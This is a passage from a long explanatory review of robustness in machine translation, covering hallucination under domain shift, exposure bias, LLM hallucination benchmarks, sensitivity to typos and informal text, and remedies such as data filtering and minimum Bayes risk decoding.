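Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, give an example that seems to show the switch. Their model, which had also learned from medical text, translated a German sentence from the Koran, "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" ("So do not listen to those who deny the truth"), as "Do not drive or use machines". The opening "Do not" probably reflects the German "nicht", but "Ableugner" ("deniers") would be rare or absent in medical texts,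 where "drive or use machines" is a standard way to continue a warning.

### Measuring how much a prediction depends on the source

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this explanation more directly. They adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs that led to it. It works backwards through the network:

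1. Take the score of the token that the model considers most likely, and treat it as a total of 1.
2. Divide this total among the neurons that fed into the score, according to how much each contributed.
3. Divide each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, and repeat this layer by layer.
4. At the input, add up the shares of the source tokens and of the target tokens already written.

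For an ordinary layer, leaving out a constant term, the share that neuron i receives from neuron j in the next layer is

R_{i←j} = R_j · z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj

Here R_j is the share of neuron j, and z_ij is what neuron i adds to the input of neuron j. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If neuron j has a share of 0.6 and receives inputs of 2, 1 and −1, the first input gets 0.4, the second 0.2 and the third nothing.

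No share disappears along the way, so for the token at position t,

R_t(source) + R_t(target) = 1

The first token depends entirely on the source because the model hasn't written anything yet. In an English–French transformer trained on a million sentence pairs, the source's share of the influence on each token then fell as the translation grew, and it dropped sharply at the end marker. Some decline is normal because, as the model writes more, there is less doubt about which source words still need translating and more text that the next word has to fit.

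Voita and colleagues then made the model continue from the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source's share dropped sharply at every position, even when the unrelated beginning was only one token long. The model also spread the remaining share more evenly over the source words, instead of concentrating it on a few relevant ones. Both changes are consistent with the idea that a wrong start can make the decoder behave like an ordinary language model.

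Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, relied more on the source and focused more sharply on particular words. This may help explain why hallucinations are more common where parallel text is scarce.

However, the shares depend on the rule used to calculate them. The researchers ignored negative contributions partly because including them in an earlier version produced patterns that didn't look reasonable. The experiment also forces the model to continue from a wrong beginning, so it shows what happens after one but not how often models produce one themselves.

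Xu's (2023) dissertation, *Stronger Inductive Biases for Sample-Efficient and Controllable Neural Machine Translation*, identifies signs of hallucination in the contributions and links them to training examples where the model learned to predict the human translation while ignoring much of the source. If a model can lower its loss this way, training does little to make it use the source more carefully later.

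### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is one possible reason that a single wrong word has such a large effect. The decoder continues from human translations during training, but from its own output in use. Because it was trained only on correct beginnings, it may learn to rely too heavily on the preceding words, even when they are wrong.

Wang and Sennrich tested whether exposure bias causes hallucinations under domain shift. They trained German–English models on medical text and tested them on the same kinds of unfamiliar text as Müller and colleagues. They then trained the models further with minimum risk training, which uses the model's own translations. The model generates several candidates for a training sentence, and a penalty measures how much each differs from the human translation. Training reduces the expected penalty:

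risk = Σ_ỹ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

Here x is the source, y is the human translation, ỹ is a candidate and Δ is its penalty, which is one minus a version of BLEU. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a hallucination with a penalty of 0.9, and a probability of 0.3 to a good translation with a penalty of 0.2. The risk is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Swapping the two probabilities lowers it to 0.41.

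Two native German speakers then rated samples of the translations. The table shows the percentage of hallucinations in unfamiliar domains when beam search kept 1, 4 or 50 candidates. Label smoothing, a common training setting, discourages a model from assigning too high a probability to any token.

| Training | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 35% | 37% |
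| Standard, then minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| With label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| With label smoothing, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

On medical text, only 1 to 2 per cent of the standard models' translations were hallucinations. To find out why the difference was so large, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that a standard model gave to the correct English translation of an unfamiliar source sentence and to a random English medical sentence of the same length. The model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability for the first few tokens, but after that it gave both about the same probability. Once a translation had started wrongly, its later tokens therefore put it at almost no further disadvantage. When the source was medical, the model favoured the correct first tokens much more strongly, so it was less likely to start wrongly.

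The same result explains why a wider search makes hallucinations more common. When the search keeps more candidates, a wrong beginning with low probability is more likely to remain among them after the first few steps, and the rest of the hallucination can then score as well as a real translation. Beam search can select a copy of the source sentence in a similar way. A developer who looked only at BLEU could miss the increase in hallucinations. For the model with label smoothing, going from one candidate to four raised BLEU from 10.6 to 11.2 and the hallucination rate from 27 to 33 per cent.

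Minimum risk training reduced hallucinations by at most about a fifth, so exposure bias is probably only part of the cause. The training also rewards better whole sentences, which may account for some of the reduction. But Voita and colleagues found that it increased the source's share of influence on predictions when their model continued from an unrelated beginning. Replacing random target words during training had a similar effect, while replacing source words reduced the source's share. Both increases fit the idea that a decoder relies less on its own output when it has learned that this output can be wrong.

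### Remedies that raised BLEU more than adequacy

Müller and colleagues tried several other ways to keep the translation closer to the source. One split words into different subword tokens each time the model saw a sentence, and another distilled the model into a new one of the same size. A third, reconstruction, added the training task of recovering the source sentence from the translation. Translating "But be subtle about it" as a sentence about renal impairment would do badly on this task, because the source could not be recovered from that translation.

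| System | Average BLEU, unfamiliar domains | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 11.7 | 35% |
| Varied word splitting | 11.2 | 37% |
| Distillation | 13.1 | 33% |
| Reconstruction | 12.5 | 29% |
| Statistical system | 11.8 | 4% |

Distillation gave the largest gain in BLEU in this table but had little effect on hallucinations. Reconstruction reduced hallucinations most, but it lowered the share of inadequate translations by only five percentage points on average and made the output less fluent. Müller and colleagues also used a model that translates in the opposite direction to choose among 50 candidates, preferring those from which the source was easy to predict. Combining this with reconstruction raised BLEU to 13.0. All these systems remained far less adequate than one would want, and they concluded that the problem needed radically different approaches.

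Sometimes a remedy only made the failure easier to see. After minimum risk training, Wang and Sennrich's model translated the sentence about deniers as "Do not apply to dleugner". This is worse English than "Do not drive or use machines", but the reader can at least tell that the model failed to translate a word.

### Larger multilingual models

The experiments described so far used small models for one language pair. Guerreiro and colleagues studied M2M-100, a family of dedicated translation models that cover 100 languages and have up to 12 billion parameters. They also tested SMaLL100, a smaller model that learned from the largest M2M model, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT.

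To look for hallucinations, they altered English sentences by misspelling words, changing capital letters or adding a common word to the start, then translated the sentences into 31 languages. They used only sentences that all the models had translated acceptably before the change, and kept the best fifth of these for each language. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its score collapsed after the change. The table gives average hallucination rates for languages with little, moderate and plentiful training data.

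| Model | Little data | Moderate data | Plentiful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.213% | 0.009% | 0.017% |
| M2M, 418 million parameters | 0.261% | 0.140% | 0.000% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion parameters | 0.083% | 0.035% | 0.000% |
| M2M, 12 billion parameters | 0.296% | 0.017% | 0.000% |
| ChatGPT | 0.059% | 0.183% | 0.000% |

These rates are far lower than in the experiment with memorised sentences, where adding a word could make a small model hallucinate on about half of them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because that experiment was a search for fragile sentences, while this one used well-translated ones. Still, the low rates suggest that a small edit rarely makes a large model hallucinate.

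Larger models didn't always hallucinate less. The largest M2M model had the highest average rate for languages with little data, and the much smaller SMaLL100 had a lower one. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest this is because SMaLL100 was trained on equal amounts of text for every language pair, and because its decoder had fewer layers, which made it rely more on the encoder. The second reason fits the idea that hallucinations happen when the decoder relies too little on the source. However, the study didn't test the two differences separately, and the rates are so low that a few sentences could change the ranking.

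Unaltered sentences were a bigger problem. The M2M models hallucinated on well over 10 per cent of them in some translation directions, mainly for languages with little data and for translation out of English. Some of the hallucinations contained toxic language that the researchers traced to the training data.

ChatGPT failed differently, mostly by writing in the wrong language, adding text after the translation or not translating at all. A definition based only on detachment from the source would exclude some of these failures, such as an accurate Spanish translation given to someone who asked for Portuguese.

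### What the 33 to 60 per cent figure means

Wu and colleagues, from Tianjin University and the Chinese company Alibaba, therefore use a broader definition for LLMs. They count output as a hallucination if it contains repetition or invented additions, or if the model fails to follow instructions by leaving the text untranslated or writing in the wrong language. In one example of an invented addition, the English speaker "got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs", but in the Chinese translation the speaker bought it on Tmall, an online shop owned by Alibaba.

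They tested 17 LLMs and found hallucination rates from about 33 per cent to nearly 58 per cent, with one model at 84 per cent. A news article, Voss (2026), in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients*, presents this range as the rate at which LLMs hallucinate in translation. It isn't, because of how Wu and colleagues chose the sentences:

1. They took about 4 million English sentences for translation into 11 widely used languages.
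2. Four LLMs translated all of them, which produced about 16 million translations.
3. Three LLMs acted as judges and flagged a translation when at least two of them found a hallucination.
4. Professional linguists checked the flagged translations, leaving 5,435 confirmed hallucinations.
5. The 17 LLMs then translated the source texts of these 5,435 cases.

The test contained only sentences on which an LLM had already hallucinated. The 33 per cent figure is the best model's failure rate on these sentences, so it doesn't show how often a user would see a hallucination.

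The original 16 million translations give a better idea of the rate. The 5,435 cases among them amount to about 0.03 per cent, or one translation in 3,000. This is probably too low, since the judges may have missed some cases. Wu and colleagues also found that the rate in the large collection varied with length. It was highest, at about 0.24 per cent, for texts of fewer than 50 characters, lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters, and higher again for longer ones. Even the highest of these rates is less than a hundredth of 33 per cent.

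The ranking of the 17 models also needs some caution. It includes the four LLMs whose failures supplied the test sentences, and each is likely to repeat its own mistakes. It also includes all three judges, two of which, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came within half a percentage point of the best result. The human checks suggest that the judges are reliable on clear cases, but a judge might still overlook the kind of detail it tends to invent itself. The newest of the 17 models dates from September 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about the best current systems.

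The test is more useful for showing how LLMs fail. Wrong-language output made up 69 per cent of the confirmed hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini and 67 per cent of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash, while invented additions made up 69 per cent of those from Qwen3-Max. The wrong language was often similar to the requested one, such as Spanish instead of Portuguese, or Chinese instead of Japanese. A reader of Portuguese would notice Spanish immediately, but could easily believe an invented detail, such as that someone had bought a box on Tmall.

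Leading LLMs hallucinated at rates close to zero on older collections of hallucinations, most of which came from earlier dedicated translation models. New systems evidently don't fail on the same sentences as old ones, so developers can't rely on a fixed list of old failures to test a new model.

### Languages with little training data

All 11 target languages in the Alibaba study have plenty of training data, so its low overall rate may not hold for languages with less. Koehn and Knowles had already shown that a shortage of data can have much the same effect as an unfamiliar domain. They trained English–Spanish systems on different fractions of a corpus of 386 million English words. With 1/1024 of the corpus, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the statistical one 16.4. At that size, the neural system translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as a Spanish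 phrase about a coordinating body and the announcement of self-determination. With 1/32 of the corpus, it translated the headline correctly.

LLMs can also learn from monolingual text, but they still translate worse where data is scarce. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, tested 15 models on 22 translation directions, with 3,000 sentences for each. Most LLMs had noticeably lower COMET scores for Arabic to Hebrew, English to Tamil and Khmer to English. Directions without English also scored lower on average than those with it.

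The difference in the second comparison may partly reflect the kind of text. The sentences for the English directions came from a WMT collection, while those for the other directions came from TED talks, Swiss government texts and a Chinese–Korean corpus.

Developers rarely publish how much of each language their models have seen, so Qian and Scherrer looked for an indirect measure. They counted how many different entries in a model's vocabulary were needed to write the test sentences in a language, and divided this by the size of the vocabulary:

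token activation rate = different tokens used for the language / all tokens in the vocabulary

The Arabic sentences used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in one Qwen model's vocabulary, or 1.63 per cent. This rate was also low for Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew in nearly every model. For most models, the combined rate of the source and target languages correlated with COMET scores at between 0.47 and 0.72. Translation also tended to be worse between languages with very different grammar.

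The token activation rate is only a rough guide to the amount of training data. In Bloomz, one of the few models with published figures, Gujarati made up 0.07 per cent of the training data and Tamil 0.50 per cent, but Gujarati had the higher activation rate. The rate also depends on the writing system and on how the developers built the vocabulary. Qian and Scherrer point out that their correlations don't establish a cause.

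They also tested models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. These models tended to write more when translating into languages with low activation rates. This looks like compensation, but the extra text didn't reliably help. In a small Qwen model, translation directions with more reasoning also had larger COMET gains over the version without reasoning (a correlation of 0.79), but in DeepSeek-V3.2 the correlation was −0.98.

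A low COMET score can mean that a model hallucinated, left something out or chose poor words, and the study didn't count these errors separately. Guerreiro and colleagues found the rates above 10 per cent in dedicated models released several years ago. It is therefore uncertain how often current LLMs hallucinate in languages such as Khmer, whose readers may also have fewer other translations to compare.

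## Misspelled and informal input: how much robustness has improved

A misspelled word seldom makes a large translation model hallucinate, as Guerreiro and colleagues found, but it can still spoil part of the translation. For years researchers accepted that neural models cope badly with source noise. Much of the evidence came from *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, in which Belinkov and Bisk (2017) added errors to transcripts of TED talks and had three systems translate them into English.

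Belinkov and Bisk collected real errors from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' essays, then replaced each word in the text that had a recorded error with an erroneous version. This changed about 40 per cent of the words in the German test. They also made artificial errors by swapping two neighbouring letters in every word of four letters or more, or by replacing one letter in every word with a neighbour on the keyboard. The table shows BLEU for German.

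| System | Clean text | Real errors | Swapped letters | Wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus (reads subword tokens) | 34.22 | 10.68 | 3.39 | 0.61 |
| char2char (reads single letters) | 29.97 | 12.68 | 5.68 | 2.96 |
| charCNN (builds word vectors from letters) | 34.79 | 14.02 | 9.25 | 6.40 |

Google Translate did little better at the time, falling from 38.7 to 18.6 with the real errors. These figures come from a stress test, since few people misspell 40 per cent of their words, let alone nearly all of them. But people can read such text. A German speaker easily translated a paragraph with scrambled letters in most of its words, while char2char produced repetitive text about "the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten".

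### What one extra letter does to the input

A one-letter typo that most readers would hardly notice may completely change the tokens a subword model receives. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is a single token in the vocabulary, whereas the misspelling "asssembly" is split into "ass" and "sembly".

Neither fragment shares a vector with "assembly", despite the similar spelling. The first is a word with an unrelated meaning. The second, "sembly", hardly ever occurs in ordinary text and is probably in the vocabulary only because the merging procedure formed it on the way to "assembly". The model has therefore had little chance to learn what "sembly" means and has to infer the intended word from the rest of the sentence.

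Modern LLMs seem to handle misspelled input most of the time. *LiteToken* tested Qwen 3 on misspelled English text and found that the eight-billion-parameter version lost 1.78 per cent of its performance. Removing leftover fragments from the vocabulary reduced the loss to 0.82 per cent. These tests covered question answering and error correction, not translation.

Subword splitting can't fully explain why misspellings hurt translation. Char2char reads single letters, so swapping two of them leaves the rest of its input unchanged, yet it still lost four fifths of its BLEU score. All three systems had trained on mostly clean text, so they had little need to learn that a misspelt word means the same as the correct one.

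### Older and newer models on the same errors

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. They used four errors that people make when typing:

- swapping two neighbouring letters
- leaving out a letter
- typing a letter twice
- hitting a neighbouring key

They introduced one type of error at a time into 10 to 100 per cent of the words in the FLORES test set and measured how far COMET scores fell. They gave COMET the clean source sentences so that the errors would not distort the scoring.

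To summarise the decline in one number, they fitted a straight line through the clean score:

COMET(p) ≈ COMET(0) + s · p

Here p is the share of words with an error, and s is the COMET-slope. A slope of −50 means that a model would lose about 50 points if every word contained an error, so a value closer to zero means a more robust model. With the usual least-squares fit, the slope is

s = Σ p · [COMET(p) − COMET(0)] / Σ p²

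where the sums run over the noise levels tested.

The table gives the slopes for English to French. OPUS is a collection of small dedicated models, and the one here has 233 million parameters. The NLLB version has 3.3 billion, and TowerInstruct, the translation model built on Llama 2, has seven billion. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-3.5.

| Model | COMET, clean text | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Wrong key |
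|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.02 | −64.33 | −47.42 | −73.35 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | −21.81 | −21.56 | −3.60 | −25.07 |
| TowerInstruct | 88.79 | −18.70 | −18.64 | −2.88 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 | −7.32 | −1.32 | −8.17 |

On clean text, OPUS and GPT-3.5 are only about one point apart. If one word in five has two swapped letters, the slopes predict a loss of 0.2 × 71.02 = 14.2 points for OPUS and 0.2 × 4.46 = 0.9 points for GPT-3.5, which would leave them at about 73.5 and 87.9. A developer who compared the two models only on clean text would miss this difference.

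The slope is less informative about text with few errors, because the formula weights each result by the square of its noise level. The result at 100 per cent therefore has a hundred times the weight of the result at 10 per cent. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that 2.18 per cent of the English words in one collection of Reddit posts are misspelt. If the linear trend holds at such low noise levels, swapped letters at this rate would lower OPUS's score by about 1.5 points and GPT-3.5's by about 0.1. The difference is still meaningful, but neither system's performance would collapse.

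A translation with a low COMET score can still read fluently. Peters and Martins used GPT-2, an older language model, to judge the fluency of translations from French, and found that NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English as the number of errors in the input grew. NLLB's COMET slope for French to English was −20.75, so some of its fluent sentences must have been wrong.

Memorisation might account for part of GPT-3.5's lead. Bloomz had memorised translations from FLORES and kept reproducing them after researchers changed the source text. If GPT-3.5 had seen FLORES in training, it might also reproduce memorised translations when the source sentences are misspelt. Its training data is unknown, so the results on FLORES alone can't rule this out.

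### Size, languages, tokens and training text

None of the open models in this comparison had special training or design features to cope with misspellings, so Peters and Martins looked for other reasons why the newer ones did so much better. NLLB has 14 times as many parameters as this OPUS model, and all the newer models cover several languages, while OPUS covers one language pair.

A large multilingual model isn't necessarily robust, though. Peters and Martins repeated the English–French swapped-letter test on an NLLB model with 1.3 billion parameters and an M2M model with 1.2 billion. Translation quality fell about as slowly for this NLLB model as for the one with 3.3 billion parameters, but it fell nearly as much for M2M as for OPUS. An NLLB model with 600 million parameters, half the size of M2M, did better than M2M but worse than the larger NLLB models. M2M was also among the models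 that rarely hallucinated after small edits in Guerreiro and colleagues' experiment, so a low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that translations remain good when many words are misspelt.

Tokenisation might explain more. Peters and Martins counted each model's tokens per English word. With wrong-key typos, the number rose from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS, from 1.40 to 2.20 for NLLB, from 1.42 to 2.47 for TowerInstruct and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. OPUS's tokeniser splits misspelt words into the most tokens, which fits its poor results. But GPT-3.5's tokeniser produced about as many tokens as NLLB's, and GPT-3.5's translation quality still fell only a third as steeply as typos increased.

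The Korean results fit this explanation less well. On a scale from 0 to 100, the token overlap between a clean Korean text and the same text with swapped letters was 50.0 for TowerInstruct and 27.6 for NLLB. Despite its greater overlap, TowerInstruct was slightly less robust when translating from Korean, with a slope of −26.16 against −22.89 for NLLB.

The training data remains a likely cause, and the slopes give some indirect evidence for it. LLMs train mostly on English, including much carelessly typed English from the web, so they should cope better with errors in English than with errors in other languages. When letters were swapped, TowerInstruct and GPT-3.5 were more robust translating from English than into English for all four language pairs. OPUS, which trains only on sentence pairs, showed the opposite pattern in all four. GPT-3.5's slope was −20.89 from Korean, but no steeper than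 −6.78 from any other language. NLLB's slope from Korean was close to its other slopes, so the Korean errors were probably not much harder in themselves.

This evidence is only suggestive, and Peters and Martins leave the cause open. The pattern is less regular for missing letters, and reversing the translation direction also changes the target language. M2M and NLLB differ in more than their training data, and nobody has retrained either model without the misspelt text.

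### Reddit posts and tweets

Artificial typing errors leave out most of what makes informal text unusual, such as slang, abbreviations, missing punctuation and phonetic spelling. Peters and Martins therefore also used two collections of social media text: Reddit posts with professional translations, and tweets that annotators had rewritten in standard spelling, which had no translations.

For the tweets, the researchers had each model translate both versions, then scored both translations with COMET-Kiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference:

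ΔQE = QE(x_clean, y_clean) − QE(x_clean, y_noisy)

Here x_clean is the rewritten tweet, y_clean is its translation, and y_noisy is the translation of the original tweet. A model that translates both versions of the tweet equally well has a ΔQE of zero.

| Model | Reddit, English–French (COMET) | Reddit, French–English (COMET) | Tweets, English–German (ΔQE) | Tweets, German–English (ΔQE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
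| OPUS | 77.51 | 80.07 | 6.54 | 4.04 |
| NLLB | 79.20 | 80.70 | 2.73 | 2.70 |
| TowerInstruct | 80.65 | 82.80 | 1.74 | 2.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | 84.72 | 1.15 | 1.32 |

As with the artificial errors, OPUS did worst and GPT-3.5 did best. TowerInstruct beat NLLB in all four columns, which it had not always done with the artificial errors. In French–English, OPUS and GPT-3.5 were 0.24 points apart on clean FLORES text and 4.65 points apart on Reddit. Memorisation is also less likely to explain the whole difference, since the tweet collection has no translations to memorise.

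The Reddit result can't be attributed to spelling alone, because Reddit also differs from FLORES in subject matter and style. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that training on artificial misspellings made no significant difference on the same Reddit collection, which suggests that things other than spelling make it hard to translate.

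The tweets isolate the effect of non-standard language better, and they seem to be harder for an LLM than typing slips. About 7 per cent of the words in the English tweets are non-standard. At that rate, GPT-3.5's slopes for English to German predict a loss of 0.1 to 0.6 points, depending on the kind of error, but its ΔQE was 1.15. The comparison is rough because the two scores are on slightly different scales.

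COMET-Kiwi may also give a better ΔQE to a model that turns slang into standard language than to one that translates it into equally good slang, because the metric is biased towards standard language, according to earlier work cited in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025).

A corpus with original text, a cleaned version and a human translation has been available since 2023, although Peters and Martins, who wanted to use one, believed that none existed. *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025* (Bawden and Sagot, 2025) describes a revision of this corpus, which contains English Reddit posts, hand-corrected versions of them and translations into five languages. The revised corpus was one of the specialised tests at the 2025 WMT competition.

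### Typing errors in newer LLMs

GPT-3.5 dates from 2023, and newer LLMs don't necessarily do better, since many are much smaller. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. To imitate human typing, the study's program uses each language's keyboard layout, puts more errors into longer words, and swaps two letters only if they are typed with different hands. On average, people judged 10 of 15 English sentences with these errors natural, compared with fewer than 5 when the program ignored the keyboard.

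Typing errors reduced the performance of models of every size. With errors in 10 per cent of the words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9 per cent of its score and the largest lost 3.7 per cent. Size made no consistent difference in the Qwen family, where the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7 per cent and the middle one lost 8.2 per cent. These figures average several tasks, including multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems, so they don't show how much translation suffered. Mathematics was particularly sensitive to typing errors.

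Zhao and colleagues report separate FLORES translation scores for one model, the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They compared errors of their own design with random errors and with changes that Wikipedia editors made.

| Kind of error | 10% of words | 40% of words | 70% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 35.47 | 30.16 | 24.21 |
| Imitated typing errors | 35.35 | 31.39 | 29.68 |
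| Changes from Wikipedia | 35.20 | 28.12 | 22.47 |

At 10 per cent, the kind of error made almost no difference. At 70 per cent, the model did much better with imitated typing errors than with random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its training text contained similar errors, which would fit the evidence from the slopes. They also say that the model was relatively robust to the Wikipedia changes, but for translation these did the most damage, probably because some of them replace a word with one that has a different meaning. A model cannot recover the original word in those cases, and arguably it should translate the word as written.

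The Gemma models were more robust when translating from English than into it, as GPT-3.5 and TowerInstruct had been with swapped letters. With errors in 10 per cent of the words, their average performance across all tasks fell by 11.9 per cent on Russian and 10.6 per cent on Bengali, but did not fall on English. Testing a system only with misspelt English will probably overestimate its robustness in other languages.

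Translation results from 2026 are limited. *Lius* (2026) presents a translation model for Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia, and includes a few examples with misspelled input. The model translated "emudian", a misspelling of "kemudian" ("then"), as "abis itu", but a few examples can't show how often it succeeds. The strongest current LLMs are much larger than the open models that Zhao and colleagues tested. They probably lose less translation quality to ordinary typing errors, but none of the results here measure how much less.

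### When repairing the input is the wrong goal

All these tests assume that a system should ignore the errors and translate what the writer meant. Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021) question this in *Sometimes We Want Translationese*. A language learner may want to see the mistakes in a sentence, and a poet may have chosen an odd word order on purpose. They also point out that "the man bit the dog" is unlikely but clear, and a system shouldn't turn it into the more likely "the dog bit the man".

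To measure the two goals separately, they rearranged the words of English sentences in 16 ways. Some were random shuffles, and others exchanged words of a certain kind, such as nouns, or rearranged the grammatical structure. They then compared each translation with two references:

robustness = average similarity of M(ψ(x)) to y
faithfulness = average similarity of M(ψ(x)) to ψ(y)

Here x is the English sentence, y is its human translation, ψ is the rearrangement and M is the model. The similarity is BLEU or a measure based on the number of edits.

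For example, let x be "The dog sees the man" and y "Der Hund sieht den Mann". Swapping the nouns in x gives "The man sees the dog", and swapping them in y gives the correct translation, "Der Mann sieht den Hund". A model that outputs this translation gets a perfect faithfulness score. To get a perfect robustness score, it would have to output "Der Hund sieht den Mann" again, which reverses the meaning of the new sentence.

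Parthasarathi and colleagues tested OPUS models from English into seven languages on rearranged sentences. Robustness scores were generally higher than faithfulness scores for every rearrangement and language. The models behaved as though they had restored the original sentence before translating it.

The comparison is somewhat biased against faithfulness because English and Japanese order their words differently, so a randomly shuffled English sentence has no exact Japanese equivalent. Even a model that preserved the disorder would rarely match the shuffled reference, and its faithfulness score would be low. The result is more convincing for exchanged nouns, where a correct translation usually exists.

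OPUS models repair word order but can't handle swapped letters, plausibly because of subword splitting. Rearranging words leaves each token intact, so the model can still reconstruct a likely sentence from them. Swapping letters often destroys the tokens. A model can therefore be too robust to reordered words and not robust enough to swapped letters.

Programs that transcribe scanned pages have a similar problem. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that vision-language models corrected the spelling in historical Uruguayan documents without being asked. They did so inconsistently, which makes the corrections hard for a historian to detect. A conventional program kept the old spellings but misread some words.

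Even human translators follow different rules for informal text. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden compared the instructions behind four collections of translated social media text. Translators had to correct spelling and grammar in all four, but the instructions differed on much else. In one collection, translators replaced "gooooaaaal" with the standard spelling, while in the other three they kept the drawn-out letters in some form. In the collection that standardised least, they translated "ouiii" as "yesss".

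A model's score can therefore depend on which collection's rules it follows. Gemma 2, with nine billion parameters, standardised most text by default. When Nishimwe and colleagues gave it the rules of the most standardising collection, its COMET score on that collection rose by only 0.21 points, while the rules of the other three collections lowered that score. On one of those three, instructions raised Gemma's score by up to about nine points, mostly because it stopped leaving out usernames. TowerInstruct mostly did not follow the instructions.

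Gemma also softened swear words. It translated a French complaint about a "réveil casse couille" as "a rough awakening", while the human translator wrote "a pain in the ass of a wake-up". When instructed to keep profanity, Gemma wrote "a shitty wake-up".

Instructions about style don't help a model that has misread the source. One French message begins "Thomas stoplé qitte nabila", where "stoplé" is a phonetic spelling of "s'il te plaît" ("please"). The writer is asking Thomas to leave Nabila. Gemma translated this as "Thomas stopped, quit Nabila", and made the same mistake when given the instructions.

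## Designing more robust translation systems

The failures described so far have different causes, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another. Training a model on misspelt text, for example, won't stop it from following a gender stereotype. Most remedies also require more computing time or somewhat reduce translation quality on ordinary text.

### Habits learned from bad data

The obvious remedy for wrong sentence pairs is to delete them before training. Gupta, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness in Real-World Neural Machine Translation Engines*, describe the filters used by their company, Iconic Translation Machines. The program removes a pair if:

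- one side consists mostly of punctuation and other symbols, or only of digits
- the target is a copy of the source
- the pair already occurs elsewhere in the corpus
- one side is very short, or the ratio of the two lengths is far from the corpus average
- one side is in the wrong language

Small transformers trained on about 200,000 German–English pairs from the KDE software project scored 33.7 BLEU with the company's pipeline and 31.4 with a standard set of tools. The translations were also less repetitive with the company's pipeline.

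Filtering probably didn't produce the whole gain. The company's pipeline kept only 1.6 per cent fewer pairs than the standard tools. It also repaired faulty characters and used a different validation set (the held-out sentences developers use to pick the best version of a model).

Filters like these need little computation, but they catch only obvious errors. Meng and colleagues found that common filters did no better than chance at recognising realistic misaligned pairs. Stricter filtering risks deleting good non-literal translations. Selecting data by predicted memorisation is still experimental.

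### Copies and hallucinations that beam search selects

When bad pairs remain in the corpus, a different way of choosing the output can limit their effect. Beam search looks for the most probable translation, which may be a copy of the source or a fluent sentence about something else. Minimum Bayes risk decoding looks for the candidate that is most similar to the others:

1. Draw n translations from the model at random, according to their probabilities.
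2. Compare each one with all the others, using a similarity score such as chrF.
3. Return the one with the highest average similarity.

y* = argmax_i (1/n) Σ_j u(s_i, s_j)

Here s_i and s_j are sampled translations and u is the similarity score. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model starts copying the source with a probability of 0.05. About 5 of 100 samples are then copies, and the other 95 are translations that differ in wording. Suppose also that the average similarity is 0.5 between two translations and 0.1 between a copy and a translation. A copy then has an average score of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 0.15. A translation has the higher score, about 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.48, and is selected even though the copy is more probable than any single translation.

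Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested minimum Bayes risk decoding on models trained with some pairs in which the target was a copy of the source. When about 10 per cent of the training pairs were copies, beam search copied around half of the test sentences, while minimum Bayes risk decoding copied fewer than 10 per cent. Minimum Bayes risk decoding also reduced hallucinations when a medical model translated unfamiliar kinds of text, though its chrF score was higher than beam search's in only two of the four unfamiliar domains.

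The method works only if bad candidates are a minority or differ from one another. If most of the samples contain the same stock sentence, the method will choose it.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, since Müller and Sennrich usually drew 100 samples per sentence and compared each with all the others. On text like the training data, the method came close to beam search but didn't beat it. It also reproduced the biases of the similarity score. The German–French reference translations averaged 20.19 tokens, while the method's output averaged 20.89 with a version of chrF that rewards completeness and 18.02 with one that rewards precision. The method still underused rare words, because a word that appears in few samples makes a candidate less similar to the rest. Systems that use language models to choose among candidates, like the 2026 WMT entry described earlier, may likewise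 reproduce those models' biases.

### Rare words and unusual input

In the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English, the most frequent 30 per cent of distinct words make up 95 per cent of the text. Gowda (2022) points out in *The Inevitable Problem of Rare Phenomena Learning in Machine Translation* that much of the information is in the other 70 per cent of words, on which a model gets little training.

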